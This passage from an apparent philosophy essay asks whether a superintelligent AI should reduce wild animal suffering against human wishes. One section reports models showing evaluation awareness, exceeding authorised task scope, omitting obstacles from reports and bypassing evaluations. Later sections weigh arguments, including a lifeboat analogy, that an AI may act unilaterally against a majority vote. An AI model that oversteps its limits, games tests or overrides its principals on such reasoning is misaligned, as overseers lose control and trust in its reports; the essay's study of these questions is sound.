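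Delon and Purves saw some hope in agreement across ecological models. Such agreement is informative when the models make very different assumptions, because they are then unlikely to share a mistake. To get the same benefit from several AIs, people would need systems built on separate data and methods, and reason to think that the AIs had no common interest in getting the plan approved.

### Correct counts and a bad measure of welfare

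These checks all work best on things people can count. An AI could forecast the number of frogs correctly every year and still be wrong about how the frogs feel. Delon and Purves say that ecological models could help reduce suffering only if they included well-being "or some proxy for it". Population size is a poor proxy, as Katz's argument about counts implies.

Counting early deaths is better but can also mislead. Suppose 100,000 tadpoles die in a pond each year, after suffering for an hour each. An edit halves the deaths, but the tadpoles that still die have a slower disease and suffer for three hours each. Total suffering rises from 100,000 hours to 150,000. The AI's forecast of 50,000 deaths would be exactly right, and anyone who checked it against the pond would trust the AI more.

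A capable AI might make this problem worse by searching harder for the best plan. Suppose it scores a thousand plans on a proxy, and each score is the plan's true effect on welfare plus an error. The plan with the highest score is likely to be one that the proxy overrates. If effects and errors follow bell curves of the same width, about half of that plan's apparent advantage will be error. For example, an AI that measured suffering by how much animals writhe might choose a genetic edit that stopped the writhing but not the pain. Johannsen's genetic painkillers would need a test that could distinguish edits that stop pain from edits that only stop writhing.

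Several proxies for an animal's welfare are less likely to mislead people than one. Researchers can measure stress hormones, although these also rise when an animal mates. They can also let animals choose, and have found that lame chickens eat more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens do. This is good evidence about chickens, but such a test would be difficult to run on a fish larva that lives for three days. An AI could invent better measures, but people would need a way to check those too.

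### Suffering inside a simulation

The AI could avoid some of these limits by testing its plan in a computer simulation, which could cover a thousand years of the pond's future in an afternoon. But a detailed enough simulation of suffering animals might itself contain suffering. Moret warns in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that a civilisation with a superintelligence might run immense numbers of simulations of natural environments for research. If animal minds emerged in them, the research would multiply wild animal suffering. Moret uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for this, "mind crime".

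Whether simulated animals could suffer depends on what suffering requires. If it arises from a certain pattern of processing, a computer that reproduced the pattern would produce suffering too. If it requires living tissue, a simulated tadpole would not suffer, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet. Philosophers disagree about this, and a superintelligence might not be able to settle it.

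The simulations themselves could do a lot of harm. In the earlier example, about 199,500 young frogs die in the unedited pond each year. A thousand simulations of a hundred years each would include about 20 billion such deaths, while the edit would prevent about 10 million in the real pond over a hundred years. If the simulated deaths were as bad as real ones, the AI would have to apply what it learned to about 2,000 similar ponds to make up for the test. Field trials would add less harm, because the animals in the unedited ponds would have lived and died anyway.

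The AI could learn a great deal from equations for the number of frogs, and equations can't suffer. But it couldn't learn from them how it feels to be a frog in the edited pond. For that it might have to simulate nervous systems, so the simulations that could replace a bad proxy are also the ones most likely to cause suffering. Moret is mainly worried about an AI that neglects animals. An AI that valued all sentient beings would take the risk of suffering into account and might simulate only a few animals, or only brief periods.

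### What current AI systems are like

A superintelligence might be more or less trustworthy than present systems, but developers already have trouble with some of the checks described above. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, so developers rely on samples. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently, the test may overstate or understate how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

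Surprisingly, OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test instead of the task, respected warnings more often in ordinary use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. But OpenAI adds that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. A superintelligence would presumably recognise when it was being tested on a trial pond.

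In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back and, in some tests, failed to disclose accurately what it had done. In November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

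These doubts also apply to GPT-6 Astra's successor. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that the newer model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Such an omission would be serious in an ecological forecast, because a report on the pond could leave out the drought even if every sentence in it were accurate.

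Some models also score well without doing the task, much as an edit might stop an animal's writhing without stopping its pain. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the start-up Gray Swan, which tested for this in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the rates differ so much, one AI's good record is weak evidence about another AI.

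### Experts that people cannot check

It may seem unfair to hold an AI to such standards, because people already rely on experts they can't check. Few airline passengers could assess the design of a wing, and patients have operations they don't understand. If people could act only on arguments they could follow, they would have to refuse most modern medicine.

Relying on an AI's forecast is like relying on a pilot or surgeon when people have good indirect evidence that the forecast is sound. Passengers know that millions of flights land safely and that investigators study the crashes. Patients can ask another surgeon, who trained separately and may gain by pointing out a mistake. Surgeons can lose their licences, and a bad operation harms one patient. People could have similar evidence and safeguards if an AI proposed to rid one region's deer of warble flies. Veterinarians could see within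 a few years whether the larvae had gone and whether the herd had outgrown its food, and could stop the treatment if it went wrong.

The case for relying on the AI's forecast is much weaker when the change is permanent and affects thousands of species. The results would take decades or centuries to appear, there would be no second Earth for comparison, and perhaps nobody except other AIs could judge the work. People might also be unable to penalize an AI that controlled the intervention.

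Climate science is a harder case, since governments rely on forecasts for the end of the century that few citizens could check. But thousands of scientists, many of them competing with one another, can examine those forecasts, and researchers can test the underlying physics in laboratories and against past climates. People could reasonably rely on an AI's long-term forecast if it had similar support, even if no single person understood all of it.

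Delon and Purves themselves warn against setting the standard of evidence too high, because that risks avoidable moral catastrophes. If the AI is right about the pond, each year of further checks allows about 100,000 early deaths that the edit would have prevented.

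## Objections to intervention that would survive full knowledge

Some people would refuse to edit the frogs even if they were certain that the edit would work. Those who would drop their objection if they knew the outcome for sure have been relying on premise 3, the claim that we can't be confident of not making things worse. Walker (2022), in *Born to be Wild?*, imagines an intervention "guaranteed" to reduce wild animal suffering without cascading harms. He expects that most people would still have reservations because they feel that it would disrupt the rightful course of nature.

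Critics often accuse interventionists of hubris, and full knowledge would answer only part of this objection. Sözmen (2013), in *Harm in the Wild*, explains that the charge rests mostly on a low opinion of human competence, which certainty about the outcome would answer. But someone might also think it wrong to play God even when success is certain. Sözmen replies that refusing to intervene for this reason would mean rejecting the duty to relieve suffering outright, along with much of what we believe makes us moral agents. Few people would admire a doctor who withheld a safe cure out of modesty. This reply works against anyone who objects to power as such, but some philosophers have more specific reasons for leaving nature alone.

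### The value of wild processes

Holmes Rolston, an American philosopher who helped to found environmental ethics, values the processes that cause much of the suffering. In *Disvalues in nature* (1992), he argues that predation, parasitism, waste and death are evils that belong to a larger system that is valuable as a whole. Hettinger (1994) defends Rolston's respect for predation, which he calls "the quintessential natural process". According to Hettinger, Rolston holds that if we can't understand what something is without the process that made it, we can't consistently value the thing and reject the process. A deer is fast and alert because wolves killed its slower relatives, so on this view anyone who admires the deer should accept predation.

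Raterman (2008), in *An Environmentalist's Lament on Predation*, disputes this step, arguing that admiring deer doesn't commit anyone to admiring what wolves do to them. He compares the deer with a woman who becomes wiser through years of drug addiction. Her friends can admire who she has become and still wish she had got there some other way. Likewise, disease and famine limit the human population, but people who worry about overpopulation still regret both.

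Yet Raterman doesn't think that regretting predation obliges him to stop it. He compares himself to a father who thinks his adult son is marrying the wrong person but says nothing, out of respect for the son's autonomy. He feels a similar respect for nature's autonomy, although he would step in if a wolf attacked the family's puppy. The comparison is weak on autonomy, its central point, because the wildebeest didn't choose the hyenas the way the son chose his fiancée, and nature has no wishes to respect.

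Hettinger has since developed a view he calls respect for an independent nature, which doesn't depend on nature having wishes. On this view, independence from humans is valuable in itself, and something is natural to the extent that humans have not influenced it, so a wolf is more natural than a dog. Hettinger gives the example of Old Faithful, a geyser in Yellowstone that erupts at fairly regular intervals. If visitors learned that park staff produced the eruptions with well-timed doses of baking soda, they would stop admiring it, even though it looked the same.

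Even a perfect forecast of what a place will be like would not satisfy Hettinger, because he also cares about how it came to be that way. He would find a world lonely if people had decided where every species lived and when it rained, because they would meet only their own plans and by-products. Walker quotes his summary of the attitude behind this view, which begins "We are not boss".

Hettinger accepts that suffering in the wild is bad in itself and gives people a reason to help. He would let someone shoot a dying elk to end its pain, since that barely reduces nature's independence. He opposes eliminating predators or controlling fertility on a large scale because he thinks the loss of independence would usually outweigh the gain. His objection would therefore survive full knowledge, but because it depends on weighing the loss against the gain, a large enough gain could in principle change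 his conclusion.

The objection would still apply to an AI, even though Hettinger defines naturalness as independence from humans. He counts unintended effects such as climate change as human influence, and people would have built the AI. His complaint about a planned world would also apply to a forest managed in every detail, whether by rangers or by a superintelligence.

### Species, ecosystems and the balance of nature

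Other environmentalists value species and ecosystems rather than independence. *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering* (Sandler and Palmer, 2025) contrasts interventionists who hold that only the welfare of individuals matters with pluralists, who think that many different things are valuable in different ways. An ecosystem may have historical, cultural and scientific value, for example, which pluralists don't think can be converted into units of welfare. If pluralists were certain that an intervention would reduce suffering, they would have one good reason for it, to weigh against any loss of these other values.

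Sandler and Palmer also describe how concern for welfare alone could lead to an absurd result. If wild animals' lives are very bad, nobody can improve them, and welfare outranks other values, then the massive decline in wild vertebrates over the past 50 years would seem to be a good thing. A superintelligence could avoid this result wherever it could improve the animals' lives, as in the forest example, where an extremely competent intervener should edit the forest rather than empty it.

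McMahan answers the defenders of species by arguing that the criteria biologists use to tell species apart have no moral importance, so existing species are not sacred or irreplaceable. For instance, biologists often class two populations as separate species if they cannot interbreed, and it is hard to see why that should give either population special value. This argument works against anyone who values species as a category, but less well against someone who values tigers for their particular way of life and the millions of years that produced it, since those reasons don't depend on how biologists classify tigers.

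Horta (2018), in *Concern for Wild Animal Suffering and Environmental Ethics*, replies that people who value ecosystems already intervene to conserve or restore the ones they prefer. If what matters is that ecosystems exist, then replacing one with another that contains less suffering should be acceptable. Horta concedes that most environmentalists value the ecosystems that exist now, but they don't usually regret that these replaced earlier ones, which makes the preference look arbitrary. Environmentalists could answer that each ecosystem is a unique product of history, and that they can value it without regretting the loss of what came before, just as people can value a cathedral without mourning the church it replaced.

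Horta's argument from consistency is harder to answer. Most people who value ecosystems would let serious human needs override that value. If they refuse to do the same for equally serious suffering in other animals, they have to explain why the victim's species matters so much. Horta adds that the value of ecosystems or wildness gives little reason to oppose helping animals in cities and industrial areas. Both sides might even oppose some of the same projects, such as irrigating a natural desert, which would destroy an old ecosystem and produce more plants, and so more animals that die soon after birth.

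Some defences of ecosystems rest on a factual mistake. In The New York Review of Books, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that modern ecology has refuted the idea that nature left alone reaches a balance. She attributes the idea to city dwellers who wanted somewhere more peaceful than their own lives. If someone opposes intervention because it would upset the balance, a good enough forecast could show that there was no balance, or that the new state would be steadier. Her criticism doesn't apply to Hettinger, who can value an independent nature however much it fluctuates.

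Nussbaum also denies that any wild nature is left. African reserves depend on governments to fight poachers and spray against tsetse flies, and ships and plastic reach whales in every ocean. She concludes that people who refuse to help are still managing the animals, but doing it badly. Walker replies that wildness comes in degrees, since an ocean with one piece of plastic in it is much wilder than an ocean with millions. Nussbaum may be right that people can't avoid responsibility by not intervening, but it doesn't follow that there is no wildness left for a drastic intervention to destroy.

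### Can suffering outweigh wildness?

Walker accepts that wildness has some value in itself. He imagines that the Brazilian government builds a motorway through untouched rainforest, after painlessly moving every animal to a newly planted forest with the same physical characteristics. No animal is worse off, but he thinks something has been lost, as when a copy replaces an original painting. He objects that the defenders of wildness can't explain how much it matters.

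If objectors say that wildness has lexical priority over suffering, meaning that no amount of suffering can outweigh it, they must condemn Britain's vaccination of badgers against tuberculosis. They must also let all the fish in a lake suffocate when algae spread there naturally, even if scientists could remove the algae with a chemical that harmed nothing else. Walker finds this plainly unacceptable. But if suffering can outweigh wildness, he argues, then the suffering of billions of animals surely does. People miss this because their feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims.

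The dilemma is less complete than Walker thinks. If the wildness of one valley outweighs the suffering in it, the wildness of a thousand similar valleys outweighs the suffering in all of them, since both have grown a thousandfold. Citing the billions of animals therefore doesn't settle the question until someone has compared wildness and suffering in a single valley. Wildness also comes in degrees, so a defender could give priority only to keeping a large part of the Earth mostly wild. This rule would allow the vaccines and the chemical but forbid redesigning every ecosystem.

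Walker has a stronger argument when he says that defenders of wildness make each animal's suffering count for almost nothing. In the frog pond, someone who puts wildness first must choose it over sparing ten million young frogs over a century. Few people would make the same choice if the frogs were children. Hettinger answers that rescuing people usually takes away little wildness, as when a town raises its houses above flood level. But people have also drained whole marshes to get rid of malaria, and most of us don't think they should have accepted the deaths instead. So defenders of wildness have to hold that a frog's suffering matters far less than a person's, or find some other difference between the cases.

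### What people owe to wild animals

Clare Palmer, who wrote the review with Sandler, has proposed such a difference. In her book *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), she argues that we must not harm any sentient animal but owe help only to those with whom we have certain relations. In her view, we owe help to dogs because people bred them to depend on us, and to a squirrel hit by a car because we benefit from the roads. We owe no help to a wildebeest that falls into a river, because we didn't put it there and it doesn't depend on us. She calls the ordinary belief that we should leave wild animals to themselves the "laissez-faire intuition".

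Palmer's argument does not depend on ignorance of what intervention would do, so a perfect forecast would not change her mind. However, she denies only that people have a duty to help, and allows that helping may be permissible. Her view is therefore an objection to the claim that someone must reduce wild animal suffering, but not to an AI that chose to do so without harming any animal.

Better knowledge might even create duties on Palmer's view. She accepts that people may owe help to wild animals they have made vulnerable, for instance by changing the climate. She expects these duties to be limited, partly because it is hard to tell which animals have suffered from human influence and how to help them. Hettinger objects that this limit weakens as knowledge grows. A superintelligence might work out that a warmer climate had dried up a particular pond, which would give Palmer a reason to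 rescue its tadpoles.

Defenders of a general duty to help argue from cases like one that Sandler and Palmer describe. A hiker who finds an injured stranger in remote country should help him, though she has no connection with him. Her situation seems the same if she instead finds an overturned tortoise that will die unless someone rights it, and helping the tortoise is easier. To explain why we may still ignore the tortoise, Palmer can reply that all humans now belong to one global society, so the stranger is not a complete stranger. This gives the right answer today, but Hettinger points out that it implies people a thousand years ago would have done nothing wrong by letting strangers from unconnected societies starve. That implication seems to count heavily against the reply.

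The American philosopher Tom Regan reached a similar conclusion from animal rights. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argues that animals have a right to respectful treatment, and that we have a duty to help them when someone violates it. But only moral agents, who can weigh impartial reasons, can violate rights. A wolf is not a moral agent, so it does not violate a sheep's rights by killing it, and we have no duty of this kind to protect the sheep.

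Regan is right that a wolf violates no rights when it kills, because it is not a moral agent. But harm can be bad even when no one is responsible for it, as when an earthquake buries a village. Sözmen adds that we rescue people from tigers without first asking whether tigers are moral agents, so the duty to rescue cannot come only from violated rights. Regan's argument also covers only predation, not the hunger, disease and cold that kill many young frogs. However, even if people were certain that killing the wolf would reduce total suffering, Regan's theory would still forbid it, because the wolf has rights too.

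### Wild animals as sovereign communities

*Zoopolis* (2011), by Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, treats wild animals as members of sovereign communities with a right to run their own lives on their own territory. We don't let rich countries take over poorer ones just because they could govern them better, and Donaldson and Kymlicka think humans should show wild animals similar restraint. People may still help in ways that respect the community's independence.

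Their case contains two arguments, and a superintelligence could remove only one of them. Sözmen notes that they support a general hands-off policy because humans are fallible and might do more harm than good. This reason would no longer apply if a superintelligence could predict the effects of intervention with certainty. Their appeal to self-rule would remain, because a foreign government that could run a country perfectly would still have no right to conquer it.

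Whether wild animals govern themselves at all is disputed. In GBS Schweiz's *Crucial Questions in the Debate about Humanitarian Intervention in Nature* (2014), an interview, Kymlicka acknowledges that a strong case for sovereignty requires sufficient ability to govern oneself. Horta argues that most animals don't form political communities, and that their situation is like a humanitarian catastrophe or an irretrievably failed state. If 1,998 of every 2,000 children in a country died, other countries would not feel bound to respect its government's independence.

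Donaldson and Kymlicka argue in their book that predation and food cycles are part of the setting in which wild animals live, and don't show that the animals' communities have failed. This is a reasonable description of adult wolves, which hunt together and raise their young. It is much harder to apply to tadpoles that never meet their parents and die within days, since they have no chance to govern themselves in any sense.

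If animals benefit from self-rule because they know best what they need, an AI that knew their needs better would weaken the case for it. Nussbaum believes that animals able to choose would prefer protection from hunger and disease to being left alone. If self-rule matters whether or not it benefits animals, the AI's knowledge doesn't weaken the case, but defenders of this view then have to explain why a frog should value self-rule when it probably can't resent a benevolent conqueror as a person can.

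Hooley (2022) argues in *Wild Animal Protectorates* that sovereignty is the wrong model for wild animals and obscures how much governments must do to stop their own citizens from harming them. He suggests treating wild animals as communities under the protection of a state. An AI that accepted this model could do more for wild animals than one that treated them as sovereign, but its duties as a protector would not obviously include redesigning them.

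### Harming animals to help others

Johannsen's opposition to habitat destruction rests on the constraint against doing harm, the belief that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The constraint protects individual animals in jungles and zoos alike, and it doesn't depend on what anyone can predict. Perfect foresight would sharpen the conflict between this constraint and interventions that kill animals, because the intervener would know exactly which animals it was going to kill, whereas people who reintroduce wolves only risk the death of a particular elk.

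How much protection this gives depends on how large a benefit would justify the harm. As with Johannsen's threshold for killing, a yearly benefit will eventually add up to more than any finite limit. Only someone who thinks no benefit can justify the killing would oppose a plan no matter how long its benefits lasted.

An intervener that already controls an ecosystem may also struggle to claim that it merely allows harm. Nussbaum calls monitoring animals in a reserve and watching them starve "callous stewardship." If a superintelligence managed a valley's water, keeping a dam closed during a drought would look much more like killing the tadpoles downstream than like failing to save them.

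### A valley without predators

Suppose an AI forecasts with certainty that a plan would halve the suffering in a large valley, from ten million hours a year to five million, with no effects outside the valley. The plan would remove the valley's 500 predators and use contraceptives to keep other species from multiplying until they starved. Four predator species and six beetle species that depend on the carcasses the predators leave would become extinct, because they live nowhere else.

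| View | Verdict on the plan | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition based only on ignorance | **For** | Nothing, since the outcome is certain |
| Sentientism, adding up all welfare | **For** | A plan that reduced suffering more |
| Value of wild processes (Rolston, Hettinger) | **Against** | A gain large enough to outweigh the loss of wildness |
| Value of species and ecosystems, among other values | **Probably against** | Saving the ten species |
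| Palmer | **Not required,** and wrong if it harms the predators | Proof that people caused the suffering |
| Regan | **Against killing;** no duty to stop the hunting | Removing the predators without violating their rights |
| Donaldson and Kymlicka | **Against** | Proof that the animals cannot govern themselves |
| Constraint against doing harm | **Against killing,** unless the benefit is large enough | Sterilising the predators and letting them die naturally |

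People can therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about the plan. They want different changes to it, and making some of those changes is a technical problem. If the AI sterilised the predators and let them live out their lives, it would avoid most of the harm that Palmer, Regan and the defenders of the constraint object to. It would also need to use harmless contraceptives and, if the beetles can suffer, keep them from starving. These changes would not save the ten species or leave the valley unmanaged.

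### Could technology reconcile these views?

Instead of removing the predators, the AI might redesign them to eat plants, as McMahan and Pearce have proposed, so that their descendants could remain in the valley. Whether this would save the four species depends on what people value in them. A grazing tiger would keep its stripes and ancestry, but someone who valued the tiger as a hunter would consider it extinct. Nussbaum objects that engineering predation away would not show respect for animals that we shouldn't blame for their nature. She also fears that the prey would then overrun their habitat, but the AI would settle that worry if it could predict the outcome with certainty.

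The predators could go on hunting if the AI gave them something else to hunt. Nussbaum argues that a cat needs the chance to use its hunting abilities, and that it can do this without killing a bird. The San Diego Zoo hid meatballs around its leopards' enclosure for the same reason. She thinks such substitutes need separate enclosures, and Sandler and Palmer report the worry that an ecosystem run for animal welfare would amount to "a large zoo". A superintelligence might instead release artificial prey of cultured meat that ran and hid but felt nothing, and this prey could even feed the six beetles. Both Nussbaum and sentientists should welcome this.

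Teaching notes on Raterman's essay on Hettinger's website describe another possibility, in which the prey are anaesthetised and the predator eats only part of them. This would remove most of the suffering from predation and perhaps the death too. Raterman suggests that even a painless death would matter, because it prevents an animal from satisfying its other desires. Such a death would therefore be better than a painful one but still regrettable.

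Pearce's own, more radical proposal is to use genetic engineering to replace pain throughout nature with what he calls "heritable gradients of bliss". An animal would still notice damage because it would feel less good than before. On a scale from −10 for agony to +10 for bliss, a frog today might be at +2 in a warm pond and fall to −8 when a heron seizes it. After Pearce's change, it might fall from +9 to +1, so it would still have a motive to escape. Raterman notes that most people wish their bodies could warn them about a hot stove without hurting so much.

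Such an edit could leave all ten species in the valley, with the predators still hunting and the young still dying early. People who object only to suffering could then accept nature much as it is, and those who value species would lose little if the animals behaved as before. But Sandler and Palmer describe accounts of welfare on which feeling good is not enough for a good life, because an animal's autonomy and dignity also matter, or its living well as the kind of animal it is. On such accounts, a frog that enjoyed being eaten might have a worse life than it seemed to.

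The AI could go further and replace the valley's animals with copies that looked and behaved the same but felt nothing. A sentientist would accept the copies only if the original lives contained more bad than good, because the copies would have no pleasure either. People who value species might accept living frogs edited to feel nothing, but probably not machines shaped like frogs. In Walker's rainforest, only the trees are replaced. If that loses something, replacing the animals as well surely loses more.

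These proposals narrow the disagreement among people who care about suffering, species or harm, but they don't address the concern of those who value nature's independence from people. Palmer has argued that pikas edited to withstand a hotter climate would be living there by human plan. The same would be true of every animal in Pearce's valley. A more capable AI could make the valley look more natural, but it would have decided more about what lived there, just as park staff with a perfect supply of baking soda would have more control over Old Faithful.

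Dividing up the land might partly satisfy both defenders of wildness and sentientists. The AI could manage some regions and leave others alone, as the rule about keeping a large part of the Earth mostly wild would require. Some nature would remain independent and there would be less suffering than before, but animals in the unmanaged regions would still suffer in ways the AI could have prevented.

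Nature could also regain its independence with time. Hettinger compares human influence to boot prints in spring snow, which disappear, so a place that people have changed can become wild again. If an AI edited the valley's animals once and then left, ten thousand years of evolution might make the valley independent by his standard. But if animals that felt pain left more descendants, natural selection would bring pain back too. To prevent that, the AI would have to stay, or make a change so lasting that evolution couldn't remove it.

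## Whether suffering on this scale could justify overriding human wishes

Even the best compromise would leave some people opposed. Suppose everyone who lives around the valley learns everything the AI knows about its plan, and a majority votes to leave the valley alone. If the AI went ahead anyway, it would be acting unilaterally, that is, without the agreement of those who have a claim to decide.

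The case for overriding human wishes starts with the enormous number of animals that suffer. The AI knows that its plan would reduce their suffering, so nobody can object that it might not. Most opponents want nothing for themselves, only for frogs, deer and fish to go on living as they do now, which for most of these animals means dying young. If a majority voted to let another group of people starve to preserve the scenery, few of us would think the vote settled the matter.

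### Counting the animals

Tomasik estimates, as Delon and Purves report, that there are about 12 trillion wild vertebrates, or roughly 1,500 for each living person. *Measuring Wild Animal Welfare Attitudes*, a survey article by Sleegers, Moss and colleagues (2025), gives newer figures of 88 billion wild mammals, 100 billion birds and 1,000 trillion fish. The mammal and bird figures are fairly close to Tomasik's, but the fish figure is a hundred times higher, at about 125,000 fish per person, and makes up nearly the whole total. The size of the problem therefore depends mostly on how many small fish live in the sea and whether they feel anything.

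The estimated total welfare of wild animals remains large even after heavy discounting. In *Wild animal ethics*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo puts the number of wild animals, including invertebrates, in the quintillions. He supposes for the sake of argument that only one percent of them have any welfare, and that those have on average one percent as much as a human. Even one quintillion animals would then have as much welfare as 100 trillion people. Nobody knows whether either one percent figure is right, and intervening in the lives of so many animals could also do harm on a huge scale.

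### Preferences about how others live

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a reason to disregard some of the wishes against the plan. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people should get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Forty people want to swim, 60 want to see plays, and another 30 never swim but favour the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 70 votes to 60, although more people want the theatre for themselves. Dworkin thought counting the extra 30 votes was a form of double counting, since the swimmers' wishes gain weight merely from other people's approval. He was most concerned about racists, whose wish that Black citizens should have less would otherwise count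 as a reason to give them less.

In Dworkin's terms, a hiker who wants to watch wolves in the valley has a personal preference, while someone who will never go there but wants the wolves to keep hunting has an external one, about how wolves and deer live. If only personal preferences counted, opposition to intervening would shrink considerably. Support would shrink too, because an animal advocate's wish that the deer suffer less is also external. The AI would then be weighing the preferences of hikers and other users of the valley against the animals' own interests. Dworkin was writing about how a state should treat its citizens, so the AI would need a separate argument, such as sentientism, for including the animals at all.

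Dworkin also accepted that people's personal and external preferences can be impossible to separate. Hettinger would find a fully planned world lonely, which is a complaint about his own life, but the remedy requires other beings to live without human control. He also thinks that nature's independence is valuable whether or not anyone wants it. The argument about external preferences doesn't apply to that belief, because he isn't asking anyone to count his wish. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin described animal species as among the things that people hold sacred. The AI would have to be confident that such beliefs are false to set them aside.

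### Why paternalism is the wrong comparison

The AI would not be paternalistic towards people if it overrode their wishes for the good of the frogs, though opponents might call it that. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, as when a law makes drivers wear seat belts, and the usual complaint is that adults are the best judges of their own good. The AI would be paternalistic only towards the frogs, by changing their bodies without their consent. Johannsen (2022), in *Précis of Wild Animal Ethics*, defends coercive intervention for animals that are not competent to choose, much as parents decide for small children.

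A closer comparison is the use of force to protect victims in another country. In 2005, United Nations member states accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, using collective force through the Security Council if necessary. If most citizens of a country want a minority persecuted, that wish is not a reason to leave the minority unprotected.

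The comparison gives the AI less support than it seems to. The states agreed to act against atrocities, and few people, if any, think they may invade a country because many of its infants die of disease. Most wild animal suffering resembles the infants' deaths, because no one is inflicting it. Victims of persecution can also ask for help, while the AI would have to infer what the frogs want. And the states agreed that the Security Council would authorise force, whereas an AI that acted alone would be authorising itself. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 over Kosovo without the Council's approval, an independent commission called the campaign illegal but legitimate, and lawyers still disagree about the precedent.

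People who forbid a superintelligent AI to reduce wild animal suffering would be preventing help, which goes further than declining to give it. Suppose a coastal town forbids its lifeboat to sail because the residents prefer an empty sea. A crew that launched anyway would be ignoring a wish it had no duty to respect. The AI would be in a similar position if its plan changed nothing for humans.

### What people say they want

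Sleegers and colleagues asked 830 people in the United Kingdom in March 2023 about specific ways of helping wild animals. The table shows average support on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral.

| Proposal | Average support |
|---|---|
| Help in natural disasters | **6.39** |
| Monitor and rescue | **6.00** |
| Vaccinate and heal | **5.65** |
| Provide for basic needs | **5.55** |
| Conduct research | **4.51** |
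| Control fertility | **4.02** |
| Genetic manipulation | **2.64** |

Participants most supported caring for animals as they are and least supported changing them, which is what most large-scale plans involve. The study was meant to validate a questionnaire, not to poll the public. About 62 percent of recruits were women, who supported intervention more than other participants did.

The same participants rated four statements about whether helping is possible, including one close to the ecological objection, that ecosystems are too complex to predict the outcomes of such efforts. The average rating across the four was 3.72, so people leaned slightly towards disagreement. Those who thought helping was ineffective were less favourable to genetic manipulation, but the correlation was only −0.18, so differences in this belief account for about 3 percent of the differences in support. For fertility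 control the figure is 1 percent. Most of the opposition therefore seems to have other sources, and proof that an edit would work might change few minds. This evidence is indirect, though, because the participants never considered an edit that was certain to succeed.

Scientists appear more sympathetic, at least to research. For *Surveying attitudes towards helping wild animals among scientists and students* (2020), the advocacy organisation Animal Ethics invited 3,905 scholars in the life sciences to take part and received 111 replies, a response rate below 3 percent. It also surveyed 226 students. It described three imaginary research projects, on vaccination, harms to animals in cities, and rescue from severe weather. In the full results, *Surveying attitudes toward helping animals among scientists and students*, between 85 and 92 percent of the scholars thought each project would produce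 useful knowledge, but only 56 percent expected university departments to support the vaccination project. Most of the obstacles that people named were practical, especially funding. Some people objected to interfering with natural processes, including a student who wrote, "It's nature, let it be". Such objections made up 6 percent of those the scholars named for vaccination and 10 percent for severe weather.

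Animal Ethics suspects that sympathetic scholars were more likely to reply, and some respondents confused research with intervention. The study also left out the most contentious proposals, such as redesigning predators, so the results don't show that scientists would accept them.

Two American surveys asked about drastic changes. Faunalytics' *Wild Animal Suffering* describes a study of 1,371 online volunteers, surveyed before and after they read a short argument for action. Support for redesigning ecosystems, and for removing predators and managing their prey, began low and rose by roughly 5 to 10 percent. Support for a vaguer proposal, to reduce suffering even through significant changes to nature, began higher but fell by nearly 20 percent among people whose text emphasised intervention. In Animal Charity Evaluators' *Does Animal Advocacy Messaging Influence Support for Policies Affecting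 Wild-animal Suffering?*, which surveyed more than 600 people, answers on destroying habitats averaged around "Somewhat Oppose". Participants who had read a leaflet on the environmental harm of animal farming were slightly less supportive of measures to reduce wild animal suffering. The p-value was 0.060, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100 if the leaflet had no effect.

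The surveys of the general public covered only self-selected volunteers in two rich countries. They suggest that many people want wild animals helped but dislike the methods that could help most of these animals, and that a paragraph of argument can change their answers. The AI would mainly be overriding people's views about how to help wild animals, and would do so before anyone had seriously tried to persuade them.

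### Who has a claim to decide

Knowing the best decision doesn't give anyone the right to make it. An economist who had worked out the best possible budget would still have no right to impose it on a country. Political philosophers use the word "legitimacy" for the right to decide, and many of them hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. People who drink the valley's water or graze sheep there would have a stronger claim to a say than people who like to think of it as wild.

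The same principle covers the animals, if their interests count, and they outnumber the people. Somebody would have to represent them, and if the AI appointed itself, nobody could remove it for doing so badly. Sebo expects that societies will need to give wild animals political standing. Suppose people adopted a constitution that gave animals a right to relief from severe suffering and appointed the AI to enforce it. The AI could then act against a majority's wishes about one valley, as a court may protect an unpopular minority. It would not be acting unilaterally, because people had accepted the rules beforehand and could change them.

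People might never adopt such a constitution, since the animals that suffer can't vote. Legislatures full of slaveholders didn't free slaves, and we admire those who broke the law to help slaves escape. A right to share in decisions surely doesn't include a right to keep others in misery. But the people who hid escaped slaves had too little power to impose their will on a whole country if they were mistaken. Because a superintelligence could do so, it is more important that people can check its decisions.

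### What people would lose

A sentientist has to count any harm to people. The plan for the valley would spare animals five million hours of suffering a year. Suppose a million people care about the valley, and each year the plan causes each of them distress as bad as one hour of an animal's suffering. The plan is still worthwhile, because it prevents five times as much suffering as it causes. If the distress were as bad as six hours, the plan would do more harm than good. Dworkin's distinction might let the AI exclude these people's votes, but not their distress, because distress is an experience and sentientists count experiences.

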